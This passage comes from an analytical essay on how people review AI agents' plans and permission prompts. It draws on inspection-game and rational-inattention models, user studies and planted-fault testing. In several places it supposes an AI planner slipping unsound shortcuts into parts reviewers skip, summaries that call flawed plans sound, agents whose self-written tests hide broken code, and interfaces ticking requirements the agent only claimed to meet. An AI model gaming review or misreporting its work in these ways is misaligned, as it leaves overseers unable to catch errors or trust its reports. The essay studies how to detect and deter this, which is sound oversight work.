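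Disclosure rules can fail for the same reason. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, argues that a rule that would help fully attentive consumers can be useless to inattentive ones, because a firm can comply and still overload them. Even requiring an easy format can fail if the firm makes the product itself more complex, so she suggests that regulators may have to regulate the product. Similarly, a one-page limit on plan summaries would do little if the agent could combine five migrations in one plan, so the firm using the agent should also limit what a single plan may contain.

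### Faults move to where nobody reads

The earlier rules for dividing reading time treat the chance of a fault in each part as fixed. In the loyalty plan, the reviewer with twenty minutes never opens the message to members. If the agent or its developers can learn this, careful work on the message no longer helps a plan get approved, and the 30% chance of a fault there may rise. The same can happen to whole plans once a firm stops reading them.

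The response to limited attention isn't always easy to predict. In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) trained simulated managers and employees with reinforcement learning, a method in which programs learn from rewards. Attending to employees reduced the managers' reward. When this penalty applied to observing effort, the employees worked harder for essentially no extra pay. When it applied to observing output, the pay gap between more and less able employees closed.

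Game theorists study the simplest version as an inspection game. Suppose an unsound shortcut gains the planner 1 if it gets through and loses it 9 if the reviewer catches it. If the reviewer reads a randomly chosen share k of plans closely enough to catch every shortcut, the planner's expected gain is

(1 − k) × 1 − k × 9 = 1 − 10k

which is zero at k = 10%. Reading slightly more than one plan in ten, chosen at random, is therefore enough to deter the planner from taking the shortcut in any plan. In general,

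share to read = gain / (gain + penalty)

If a close reading catches only 80% of shortcuts, the reviewer needs to read 12.5% of plans. The formula leaves out the firm's own loss, which determines whether deterrence is worthwhile but not how often to read. That depends on the planner's incentive to take a shortcut. If a shortcut gained the planner 3 instead of 1, the reviewer would have to read a quarter of the plans.

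The planner must not be able to tell which plans the reviewer will read. Reading every tenth plan would deter shortcuts only in those plans. Reading four random pages of every forty-page plan takes as long as reading a random tenth of the plans in full, and has the same 10% chance of finding a fault confined to one page. But if a fault shows only when two pages are compared, the chance of reading both is under 1%, so reading a few randomly chosen plans in full deters such faults much better.

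The value-of-information formulas assign no value to any of these random readings, because a deterred planner submits no shortcuts for the reviewer to find. A reviewer who follows the formulas will therefore stop reading, and the shortcuts will return. Suppose a close reading takes an hour and costs 12, and the reviewer decides afresh each day whether to do any. In equilibrium, the reviewer reads 10% of plans and the planner takes the shortcut in 12/900, or 1.3%, of them, just often enough to make an hour of reading worth 12. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 cuts the reading to 1% of plans but leaves the shortcuts at 1.3%, because their frequency depends on what makes reading worthwhile for the reviewer.

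The shortcuts disappear if the firm commits itself in advance, for example by requiring a close reading of each plan that a program picks at random after the agent has submitted them. The readings then cost an average of 1.2 per plan, and the payoff is 98.8 per plan, compared with 86.7 without the commitment. The readings also measure how many plans are flawed.

Robert Townsend's 1979 model of lending, known as costly state verification, helps to settle which reports to verify. Only the borrower knows how well a project turned out, and the lender must pay for an audit to find out. If the lender has to audit a given report either always or never, the best contract is an ordinary loan. The borrower repays a fixed sum, and the lender audits only borrowers who say they can't pay, because that is the claim a dishonest borrower would make. In plan review, the corresponding claim is that the plan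 is sound. A planner gains nothing by reporting a flaw in its own plan, so the reviewer can usually act on that report without checking it. Lenders can audit every borrower who claims to be unable to pay because few do, but planners describe nearly every plan as sound. The reviewer therefore has to verify at random, which Townsend showed can also be the better policy for lenders.

### How well the models fit an AI planner

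Both the inspection game and the lending model assume a planner that responds to gains and penalties, but many flaws in AI plans are probably plain errors. An agent gains nothing by writing a script that drops accented names, so random reading won't deter the error. For errors like this, the reviewer should spend the time where reading is worth most, as in the earlier procedure. A firm that doesn't know which kind of flaw it faces can spend a fixed share of its review time on random readings and allocate the rest by the value of reading.

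An agent can also behave like the planner in these models without intending anything. If a developer trains it on reviewers' verdicts, the training reinforces the behavior behind every approved plan, including plans whose flaws the reviewer missed. Over many rounds, faults could become more common in the parts that reviewers skip. The penalty of 9 has an effect only if it is part of the training. One firm's rejection may not change its agent unless the vendor collects verdicts and trains on them. Without a penalty, the formula gives a reading share of 100%, and even then reading can only catch shortcuts, not deter them.

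Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model assumes that the sender sticks to a known rule, which suits an AI system better than a human planner. A prosecutor might be tempted to depart from the rule, but a single model writing thousands of summaries will tend to describe flawed plans as fine at a fairly steady rate. The firm can estimate that rate from plans that reviewers later read in full.

Even without a conflict of interest, the summary may also be wrong in the same places as its reader. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines their own information with an AI system's recommendation, where both draw on a common pool of sources. The model splits the effect of the recommendation into what it adds to the person's knowledge and what the person loses by misusing it. The misuse it studies is correlation neglect, treating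 the recommendation as independent evidence when it partly repeats what the person already knows. A doctor makes this mistake by counting a test result as further evidence for an AI diagnosis that already took the result into account.

Suppose 30% of plans are flawed, and the reviewer does the five-minute reading of the copy check, which catches 60% of flawed plans with 5% false alarms. After a clean reading, the chance of a flaw is 15%, so the reviewer should still reject. The agent then reports in its summary that the copy check is in order. If the summary comes from an independent reading that is just as accurate, the chance of a flaw falls to 7%, so the reviewer should approve. Approving whenever both readings are clean gains 20 per plan on average. But if the summary repeats the page the reviewer has just read, the chance of a flaw is still 15%. A reviewer who counts it as new evidence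 approves anyway and loses an average of 41.5 per plan. If more than about a third of summaries repeat what the reviewer has read, a reviewer who always counts them as new evidence would do better to reject every plan.

Amin and colleagues find the same pattern in general. When overlap is low, a recommendation helps even a person who neglects the overlap. When overlap is intermediate, a weak AI system makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. When overlap is high, a person with the recommendation never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. These results come from a model of one particular mistake, neglecting the overlap, and a person who knew the overlap could avoid the loss by discounting the recommendation.

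They also show that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI system improves, if it keeps drawing on the same sources. So a better model that summarises the same forty pages will probably repeat about as much of what the reviewer has already read. A trial run on a copy of the database would add more, because its result comes from outside the plan. Asking a second AI system to check the summary helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the system that wrote it. A firm can estimate this difference from its ten flawed plans by counting how many flaws one system missed and the other caught.

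## How real reviewers compare with the models

The reviewer in the models knows how often plans are flawed and how much would be lost to a flaw, and never gets bored. Even an ideal reviewer misses some flaws when attention is scarce, so a miss alone doesn't show that a real reviewer made a mistake. The reviewer may have sensibly saved attention, misjudged how common flaws are, been tired, or used a display that hid the flaw. A firm should not try to correct sensible saving of attention, but it can correct misjudgment by showing reviewers the record of past flaws, reduce tiredness by shortening the queue, and fix a poor display by redesigning the screen.

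### Laboratory tests of rational inattention

In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2015), Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed that people's choices are consistent with allocating attention optimally, whatever effort attention takes, if and only if those choices meet two conditions.

The first condition is that a reviewer could not do better by replacing one action with another every time they took it. With the migration payoffs, this means at most 10% of approved plans can be flawed, and at least 10% of rejected plans must be. The second is that a reviewer could not do better by swapping the attention they give to two decisions. A reviewer fails this condition if they miss 10% of flaws that would lose 900 and 2% of flaws that would lose 20, and the two kinds of plan are otherwise alike. Swapping the miss rates would save 72 per larger flaw and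 lose 1.6 per smaller one, so no attention cost can justify this pattern.

Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh (2023) tested such predictions in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. Participants saw a screen of red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They knew the odds beforehand, could look for as long as they liked, and had a better chance of a prize if they chose well. They looked more carefully when more was at stake, as the theory predicts. Adding an option could also make an existing one more popular, which can't happen in models where people have random tastes. It did so because the new option made it worthwhile to find out which colour was more common.

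The entropy cost did worse. Accuracy rose with the reward, but more slowly than that cost implies. It also implies that people will be equally accurate whenever the same answer is right and the payoffs are the same, but participants made more mistakes when the numbers of red and blue balls were close. Maćkowiak and colleagues illustrated this weakness with 49 and 51 balls.

Other experiments suggest that people also misjudge their own attention. In one of three experiments in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (2023), Erin Bronchetti, Judd Kessler and colleagues asked people whether an image contained more correct or incorrect equations, and how much they would pay to make the task easier. People offered more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than the added benefit justified. Practice and feedback did not reliably remove the error. A reviewer might similarly undervalue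 a better summary or a quieter time to read.

The laboratory participants knew the odds and the rewards, and the experimenters knew the right answer. Firms usually have only their reviewers' verdicts.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, which ask them to allow a single action. The company suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It does not say how many plans the 39% is based on, or how many plans and prompts had something wrong with them.

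A rejection rate combines three unknowns:

rejection rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of safe requests that the reviewer rejects. Very different reviewers can therefore have the same rate. Each one in the table rejects 30 of 1,000 prompts.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts | Caught | Missed | Safe prompts rejected |
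|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything perfectly | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimally inattentive | 16 | 12 | 4 | 18 |
| Reads as if 1.2% were dangerous when 3% are | 30 | 19 | 11 | 11 |
| Reads the first 500 perfectly, then approves everything | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Rejects at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |

The second and third rows use the migration payoffs and λ = 200. A display that hid half of all dangers would produce the same counts as the tired reviewer in the fourth row, so the firm could not always identify the cause even from a full count of misses. It would also need to know when the misses happened.

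The gap between 39% and 3% has the same problem. With the migration payoffs and λ = 200, an ideal reviewer would reject 39% of plans if 15.7% were flawed, and 3% of prompts if 1.6% were dangerous. A tenfold difference in how often something is wrong would explain the whole gap, even if the reviewer's payoffs and attention cost stayed the same.

People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. In Kumar and colleagues' study of their spreadsheet tool, 10 of 24 participants (42%) changed the first plan the agent proposed. The researchers had planted no faults, and the tasks, such as making a personal budget or choosing a film, had no single right answer. Someone who improves a plan by asking for another chart might still overlook a script that drops accented names. Plan mode is also optional in many tools, so the people who see plans may be those who already intended to read them.

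Anthropic's gap counts against the idea that its users approve whatever appears on the screen. It also fits the theory's prediction that people attend more when more is at stake, since a plan settles many actions at once. But it doesn't show that people reviewing plans catch a larger share of flaws than people reviewing prompts.

Many users avoid prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic considers some common rules, such as one allowing any Python command, practically equivalent to allowing everything. This behaviour can fit the theory, which says that a person who thinks danger is rare enough should approve without reading. But these users decide once for all future commands, so they won't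 be prompted to reconsider if the agent changes.

### The planted command

Anthropic also measured misses directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic offers in place of most prompts, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

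Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to justify making auto mode the default for many customers. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked. Without that false-alarm rate, a firm can't use the formula for the value of a reading to work out what the check is worth.

The testers had little reason to be careful. They were not working on their own code, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. If a tester loses nothing by approving a bad command, the approval threshold is 100% and the best policy is to approve without reading. The 13.6% may therefore reflect optimal inattention. Developers with a live database at stake might do better, though they also see many more prompts.

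Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline doesn't look like the simulated fatigue curve in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, although fatigue is the obvious explanation. Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous command when fresh, but these testers missed most of them before they had much time to tire.

Learning could produce the same decline. Suppose a tester starts with the belief of someone who has seen one dangerous command in 189. With the migration payoffs and λ = 200, an optimal reader with that prior catches 17% of dangerous commands. After 27 more safe prompts, the estimated danger rate falls to 1 in 216, and the same reader catches only 5%. The drop is this large because both priors are close to 0.44%, below which reading isn't worthwhile. The testers' real payoffs were different, so this calculation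 shows only that the decline could happen without fatigue.

The two figures also come from different people, since each tester saw just one dangerous command. Testers who got through 50 prompts before it appeared may have clicked faster from the start. To separate tiredness from learning, an experimenter could give people a break without any new information about the danger. The break should restore the attention of tired testers, but not of testers who had learned that danger was rare.

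Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Both missed another 110. If a person had checked everything that auto mode let through, the two together would have caught 943 commands, instead of the 937 that auto mode caught alone. The testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% overall, although six catches are too few to establish a difference. In practice, a person who knows that a machine has already checked a command may read it even less carefully, as in the model by Boyacı and colleagues.

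Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what. In addition, a model graded the harm, and the figures exclude sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

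### Trust in plausible plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran the largest of these studies on plans rather than single commands, *Plan-Then-Execute*. They gave people recruited online six simulated errands, such as repaying a credit card and booking a television repair, and analysed results from 248 participants. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, wrote a plan for each errand and carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent's actions, some could do both, and some neither.

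Three of the six plans were imperfect. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and the researchers counted trust in an imperfect plan, or distrust of a good one, as misplaced. Judging from the figures, people in the two groups that could not edit plans trusted about 87% of both the imperfect and the good plans, so their answers did not help distinguish the two. Across all participants, trust was almost unrelated to plan quality (a correlation of 0.06) and more strongly related to how risky the errand felt (−0.29).

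Optimal inattention could explain the answers about trust from people who could not edit the plan, because those answers could not change it. Participants earned £8.10 an hour, plus 5p for each high-quality plan and 5p for each correct result. At that hourly rate, they earned 5p in 22 seconds, which is very little time to check a plan with more than ten steps.

But 104 of the 121 participants who could edit the plans changed at least one. On average, their changes made the plans slightly worse. The three good plans fell from a perfect score of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, while an imperfect plan for exchanging currency improved from 2 to about 2.4. That plan put two exchanges in one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. The researchers had explained this rule in a tutorial, but participants still had to remember it when reading a step that looked reasonable. The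 problem seems to be a lack of knowledge more than a lack of effort. Showing the resulting action beside each step might have helped, as He and colleagues suggest.

Their quality scores are also an imperfect guide to whether a plan deserved approval. When nobody intervened, the credit-card plan, which scored 3, led to the right result 78% of the time. The plan for a trip to Japan scored 5 but succeeded only 6% of the time, because the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Someone who trusted the credit-card plan was therefore more often right about the outcome than someone who trusted the Japan plan, but the researchers' measure scored them the other way round. When people could correct the agent's actions, the success rate for the Japan trip rose to about 23%. Spending more time on the plan would not have helped with errors that appear only during execution.

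### Making reviewers answer questions

A designer can also make people think before they approve. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that a person can't complete without some reasoning. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. The researchers planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans, and the drafts repeated it.

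One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The first question resembles the verdict-flip test, except that a language model wrote most of the possible answers and no answer counted as wrong.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the question about failure accepted the most, a statistically significant difference. However, neither group differed significantly from the control group after correction for multiple comparisons, so the simple comparison does not show that asking any of the questions is better than asking none.

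The researchers then fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and tasks, and its results contradict the raw figures. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group with both questions, the control group and the failure group. The model reverses this order, as well as the difference between tasks with and without errors. This could happen if someone had coded wrong answers as right ones when fitting the model, though the paper does not mention such a mistake. Depending on the coding, the question about assumptions more than halved either the odds of a wrong answer or the odds of a right one. Until the researchers resolve this, the experiment does not give a firm good reason to adopt the question.

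People who answered both questions gave them higher helpfulness ratings than people who answered only one, but they did not catch significantly more errors than the control group.

In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions did change what reviewers looked at, sending them back to plan steps and source documents they had skipped. Before any questions appeared, four had read the plan first, five had gone mainly to the draft, and three had used the plan only for reference. One participant, asked about assumptions, noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information missing from the source. A required question only adds effort for a reviewer who skips the plan because reading it isn't worthwhile. It is more useful for someone who wants to check the plan but doesn't know where to start.

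### Faster reading and misplaced confidence

If reviewers miss errors because of the display, a better display should help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to build one for Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype for supervising web agents. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm.

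In the first study, people supervised several errands at once with the existing display. One errand was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the child's price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed. Others had doubts but did not act on them. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway, which may have been sensible for an errand with nothing at stake.

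The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written account with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the list. They took longest with the list, about nine minutes for each wrong answer. The tasks differed between formats, and eight of the participants had taken part in the first study, so these differences are only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A summary of the steps could easily give that impression, because the errors were in how the agent had carried them out.

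The third study put the list into a full interface, with links to the agent's record, and compared it with a version of the original display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, half of which were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference too small to mean much with so few people.

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published make it possible to work out where the improvement came from.

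| Interface | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Average time to catch one | Confidence when missing one (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 271 seconds | 3.6 |
| New | 24 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 230 seconds | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came from two fewer false rejections. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, though with so few people the true difference could be zero. They were also more confident in the 11 answers they wrongly accepted, perhaps because the interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, whether or not it had.

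Caplin and Dean's first condition gives another way to judge these reviewers. With the new interface they accepted 35 answers, 11 of which (31%) were wrong. If accepting a wrong answer were as bad as rejecting a right one, accepting all 35 was still better than rejecting them all. With the migration payoffs, where the threshold is 10%, accepting them would have been a mistake that no attention cost could explain. The reviewers' extra confidence is a problem in either case because it could lead them to stop checking sooner next time.

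*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for diagrams. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs that contained errors. They understood the runs and detected errors better with a graph of the agent's workflow than in a prompt-only condition. This is consistent with the poor result for flowcharts, since a graph can be better than no graph and still be worse than a list of assumptions. Wu and colleagues also found that people succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. The green ticks worked against this if people took them as a reason to stop looking.

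### Asking and testing instead of reading

In Kumar and colleagues' study, the agent asked questions before writing its plan, and participants answered 88 of the 99. These answers supplied 37% of the new requirements that people gave the agent in plan mode, while seeing the plan prompted only 7%. Fourteen of the 24 participants praised the ability to edit or rearrange steps, but only two used it. Participants preferred having plan mode, but their workbooks were similar with and without it. Answering a question about one detail the user already knows probably takes less attention than finding the same gap in a plan. But an agent can ask only about gaps it recognises, so its questions can't replace checking the plan for errors.

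Professional developers have their own substitutes for close reading. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits on agents in advance, planned with them, monitored them as they worked and reviewed the results. Because agent-written code is hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers describe the developers' goal as efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is close to what rational inattention prescribes.

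A passing test can justify approving a change without guaranteeing that the change works. Suppose 8% of an agent's changes are broken, and its tests fail for 70% of the broken ones and none of the others. Of the changes that pass, 2.5% are broken, so with the migration payoffs the developer should approve them. If the agent wrote the tests itself and repeated its own misunderstandings in them, they might catch only 35% of broken changes, and 5.3% of the changes that pass would be broken. Approving them would still be right, but the expected loss from flawed changes would more than double, and a developer who treats a passing test as a guarantee won't look for the difference. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier research that found some agent-written fixes passed their tests but did not work.

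### Rational for whom?

None of these studies of agent reviewers varied the loss from a missed flaw while keeping the plans the same, which is the basic laboratory test. The study by He and colleagues included errands with higher and lower risk, but all the imperfect plans were in the high-risk group. If people read the same plans more closely when more was at stake, that would support rational inattention over a fixed habit of clicking. If reviewers changed their behaviour after learning the true rate of flaws, that would indicate that their prior had been wrong. If neither higher stakes nor the true rate changed their behaviour, a display that revealed the flaw would still help people who had been looking for it.

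Reviewers who pass such tests may still read less than their firm would want. Caplin and Dean's conditions concern a person's own payoffs, but a tester loses nothing by approving a command that would wipe a database, and an employee rarely bears the full loss from a failed migration. The amount of reading that is best for either of them can be far too little for the firm. If the firm changes those payoffs, a reviewer who responds sensibly to them will read more, but one who misjudges their own attention may not.

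## Testing and tuning a review procedure

The rules for thresholds and reading time depend on estimates, such as how often plans are flawed and how often a reader catches a flaw. A firm's ordinary reviews provide only some of the evidence needed to check these estimates. The firm also needs someone to read in full some plans that the reviewer would have approved from the summary, and it needs some plans whose flaws it already knows.

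### Reading approved plans in full

Suppose reviewers approve most of a firm's everyday plans after reading only the summaries. A program picks some of the approved plans at random, and a second reviewer reads each one in full before the agent carries it out. A plan counts as a reversal if the second reviewer would reject it.

Out of 40 plans, full reading reverses the decision on 2 and avoids an average loss of 300 on each. The detail is therefore worth 600 in total, or 15 per plan. If reading a plan in full costs 20, relying on summaries looks better.

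Two reversals are very weak evidence, though. The 95% interval for the reversal rate runs from 0.6% to 17%, so the detail could be worth about 2 to 51 per plan. That range is too narrow, because the average loss of 300 also comes from only two plans.

Full reading is worthwhile if it reverses more than 20/300, or 6.7%, of approvals. The closer the true rate is to 6.7%, the more readings are needed to show whether it is above or below that threshold.

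| Reversal rate in the sample | Readings needed for the 95% interval to exclude 6.7% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54 |
| 5% | about 900 |
| 10% | about 270 |
| 15% | about 60 |

The firm rarely needs 900 readings, because the two policies are about equally good when the reversal rate is near 6.7%. If the true rate is 8%, relying on summaries loses only 4 per plan compared with reading everything. At 17%, it loses 31. If the next 60 readings turned up 3 more reversals, the upper limit would fall from 17% to 11%, and the largest plausible loss from 31 to 14 per plan. The firm could reasonably stop the test there and keep reading a small sample of plans.

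The program has to choose the plans at random, because reviewers would tend to pick the ones they felt uneasy about. The sample should also include a few rejected plans. If approving a sound plan gains 100, rereading rejected plans gains more than 20 per plan on average when more than a fifth of them are sound. Where planners respond to penalties, the random readings also deter shortcuts.

The second reviewer should record which detail changed the verdict. If both reversals came from a step that gave the agent too many permissions, a line about permissions in the summary might have let the first reviewer catch both with one more minute of reading. The firm would then need to test the longer summary on a new sample, because it chose the extra line to fit those two plans.

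### Planting faults

Sampling is slow when flaws are rare, so airports test their baggage screeners by inserting stored X-ray images of guns or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags and recording whether the screeners report them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes this method, called threat image projection. It gives screeners frequent feedback and lets the airport measure their hit rates. At many airports, EU rules require screeners below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

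Riz à Porta and colleagues studied an airport where the average hit rate was 88%, but some of the images were easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 of them, they judged 34% unrealistic. They judged 8% unrealistic when the threat was projected into a bag and 65% when it was among loose items in a tray. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others were where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The researchers conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. It is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test.

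In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the results to adjust its image library. It may replace an image that nearly everyone catches and recheck one that many people miss, in case it is unrealistically hard. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no results in 2013. One reason was that software problems with new X-ray machines had left the system off for long periods. The TSA has since acted on GAO's recommendation to enforce reporting.

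The other problem was in a separate programme, in which testers tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Local staff ran these tests until the TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. A firm that plants faults in plans should likewise give the job to someone outside the review team, and check that this person is still doing it.

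The easiest faults to plant, such as a misspelt file name near the end, may be poor substitutes for real ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the causes of 95 failed agent runs. Most faults entered early, typically about a fifth of the way through, as wrong decisions or invented facts. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The study examined runs, mostly on question-answering tasks, rather than plans, but its findings suggest planting an early false claim, such as that the hosting provider stores backups separately, and leaving the contrary evidence in an attachment.

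A reviewer who catches all 60 planted faults could still have a miss rate of about 5%. If a reviewer misses a share m of faults, the chance of catching 60 in a row is (1 − m)^60, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/60. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n trials without a miss is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 faults, all caught. If six reviewers share the 60 faults equally, a perfect score for one of them is compatible with a miss rate of about 26%. The test in which Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command could therefore measure the group's miss rate but not any individual's.

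### How planting changes the reviewer

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did. Chen and Howe tested whether adding images known to contain a target could counter this in breast screening, where fewer than 1% of scans show a tumour. Their participants, who were not radiologists, looked for simulated tumours in 4% of the images. In one condition, two people viewed each image. In the other, one person viewed each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that always contained a target, which raised the overall share to 44%. The researchers told participants about the extra images.

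With the more realistic tumours, planting increased both hits and false alarms. Participants became readier to report a tumour, but there was no convincing evidence that they became better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. They also cite experiments in which planting helped only if the planted object belonged to the same category as the real target. For example, frequently planting water bottles did not improve detection of rare guns.

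A reviewer who responds to planting in this way may make worse decisions for the firm. Suppose 1% of real plans are flawed and the firm plants a flawed plan in 5% of reviews, so nearly 6% of the plans a reviewer sees are flawed. With the migration payoffs and λ = 200, an ideal reader facing that rate misses 6% of flaws instead of 43%, but rejects 9% of sound plans instead of 0.9%. In every 1,000 real plans, this stops about 4 more flawed ones, saving 3,300, but rejects about 81 more sound ones, forgoing 8,100. The reader's attention cost also rises from 3.7 to 21 per plan.

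The firm can recover much of that loss by giving rejected plans a second review. It knows which of them were planted and can remove those, which would leave about 99 rejected real plans in every 1,000, 9.5% of them flawed. That rate is close to the 10% threshold, where further information is worth most, and the second reviewer only has to check the problem the first one reported.

Planting faults makes more sense when reviewers have too little at stake to read as much as the firm would like, because a higher apparent flaw rate leads them to read more. If the firm only wants a measurement, it should plant faults rarely and accept that planting 60 will take thousands of reviews.

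*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after each case whether they had been right, apparently because the feedback confirmed how rare the targets were. Feedback given only during short periods of frequent targets made people more willing to report them, and this effect carried over into the periods that followed. A firm could therefore tell reviewers how they did on planted plans without also sending them feedback on every sound plan they approve.

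### Estimating the attention cost

Together, full readings and planted faults show how often a reviewer approves each kind of plan, which is enough to estimate λ. In the rational inattention model, the log-odds of approving a plan rise by 1/λ for each unit of payoff. Comparing sound and flawed plans removes the reviewer's general bias towards approval, so

λ = (payoff from approving a sound plan − payoff from approving a flawed one) / (difference in the log-odds of approval)

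Suppose a reviewer approved 180 of 200 sound plans and 5 of 20 flawed ones. The odds of approval are 9 to 1 for sound plans and 1 to 3 for flawed ones, an odds ratio of 27. With the migration payoffs, λ is 1,000 / ln(27), or about 303. The 95% interval is wide, from about 230 to 460, mostly because there were only 20 flawed plans.

The same figures give the flaw rate the reviewer seems to expect. At λ = 303, approving 90% of sound plans and 25% of flawed ones is optimal for someone who believes 5.2% of plans are flawed. If the true rate is 1%, the reviewer is too cautious and should see the record. If the true rate is 5%, the record won't help, and the firm has to make plans easier to read or accept the errors. If the firm tries a new summary format, it can measure whether the format lowers λ.

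The estimate of λ uses the firm's payoffs, but reviewers respond to their own. If every gain and loss matters a tenth as much to the reviewer as to the firm, the estimate will be ten times too high. A high estimate can therefore mean that plans are hard to read or that the reviewer has little at stake.

The firm can check the model by varying the stakes. Since the bias depends on what the reviewer expects before reading, the firm should estimate λ separately for each group of plans that look alike beforehand. Suppose the reviewer knows that a second group has payoffs of 200 and −1,800. If λ is still 303, the ratio of the odds should rise from 27 to 27², or 729. If the ratio stays at 27, the estimate of λ doubles to 607, which suggests that the reviewer gives every plan the same attention. Reviewers are likely to be somewhat insensitive to the stakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*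 found that when a target's rarity and its reward conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect on how people searched, although unequal rewards did improve the detection of rare targets.

### Testing for any attention cost

The estimate of λ depends on the entropy cost, but Caplin and Dean's two conditions hold for any attention cost, so the firm can check those first.

The first condition is that the reviewer couldn't gain by always replacing one verdict with the other. To check it, the firm has to apply the reviewer's error rates to the real flaw rate, because planting flawed plans makes them more common in the sample than in practice. If 4% of real plans are flawed, the reviewer who approved 180 of 200 sound plans and 5 of 20 flawed ones passes, because about 1% of the approved plans would be flawed, below the 10% threshold, and 24% of the rejected ones, above it. If fewer than 1.5% of real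 plans were flawed, the reviewer would fail, because less than 10% of the rejected plans would be flawed and it would be better to approve them all.

To check whether the reviewer matches attention to the stakes, the firm calculates what would happen if the reviewer's error rates were swapped between two groups of plans with the same flaw rate but different payoffs. If the swap would raise the sum of the two groups' average payoffs, the reviewer may not know the stakes or may be misjudging them.

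An apparent failure may also be due to chance. A reviewer who missed 5 of 20 flaws in high-stakes plans and 2 of 20 in low-stakes ones would seem to be reading the low-stakes plans more carefully. But a gap at least that large would occur about 40% of the time even if the true miss rates were equal, so the firm should collect more cases before it retrains anyone.

### The review needed to reach a target

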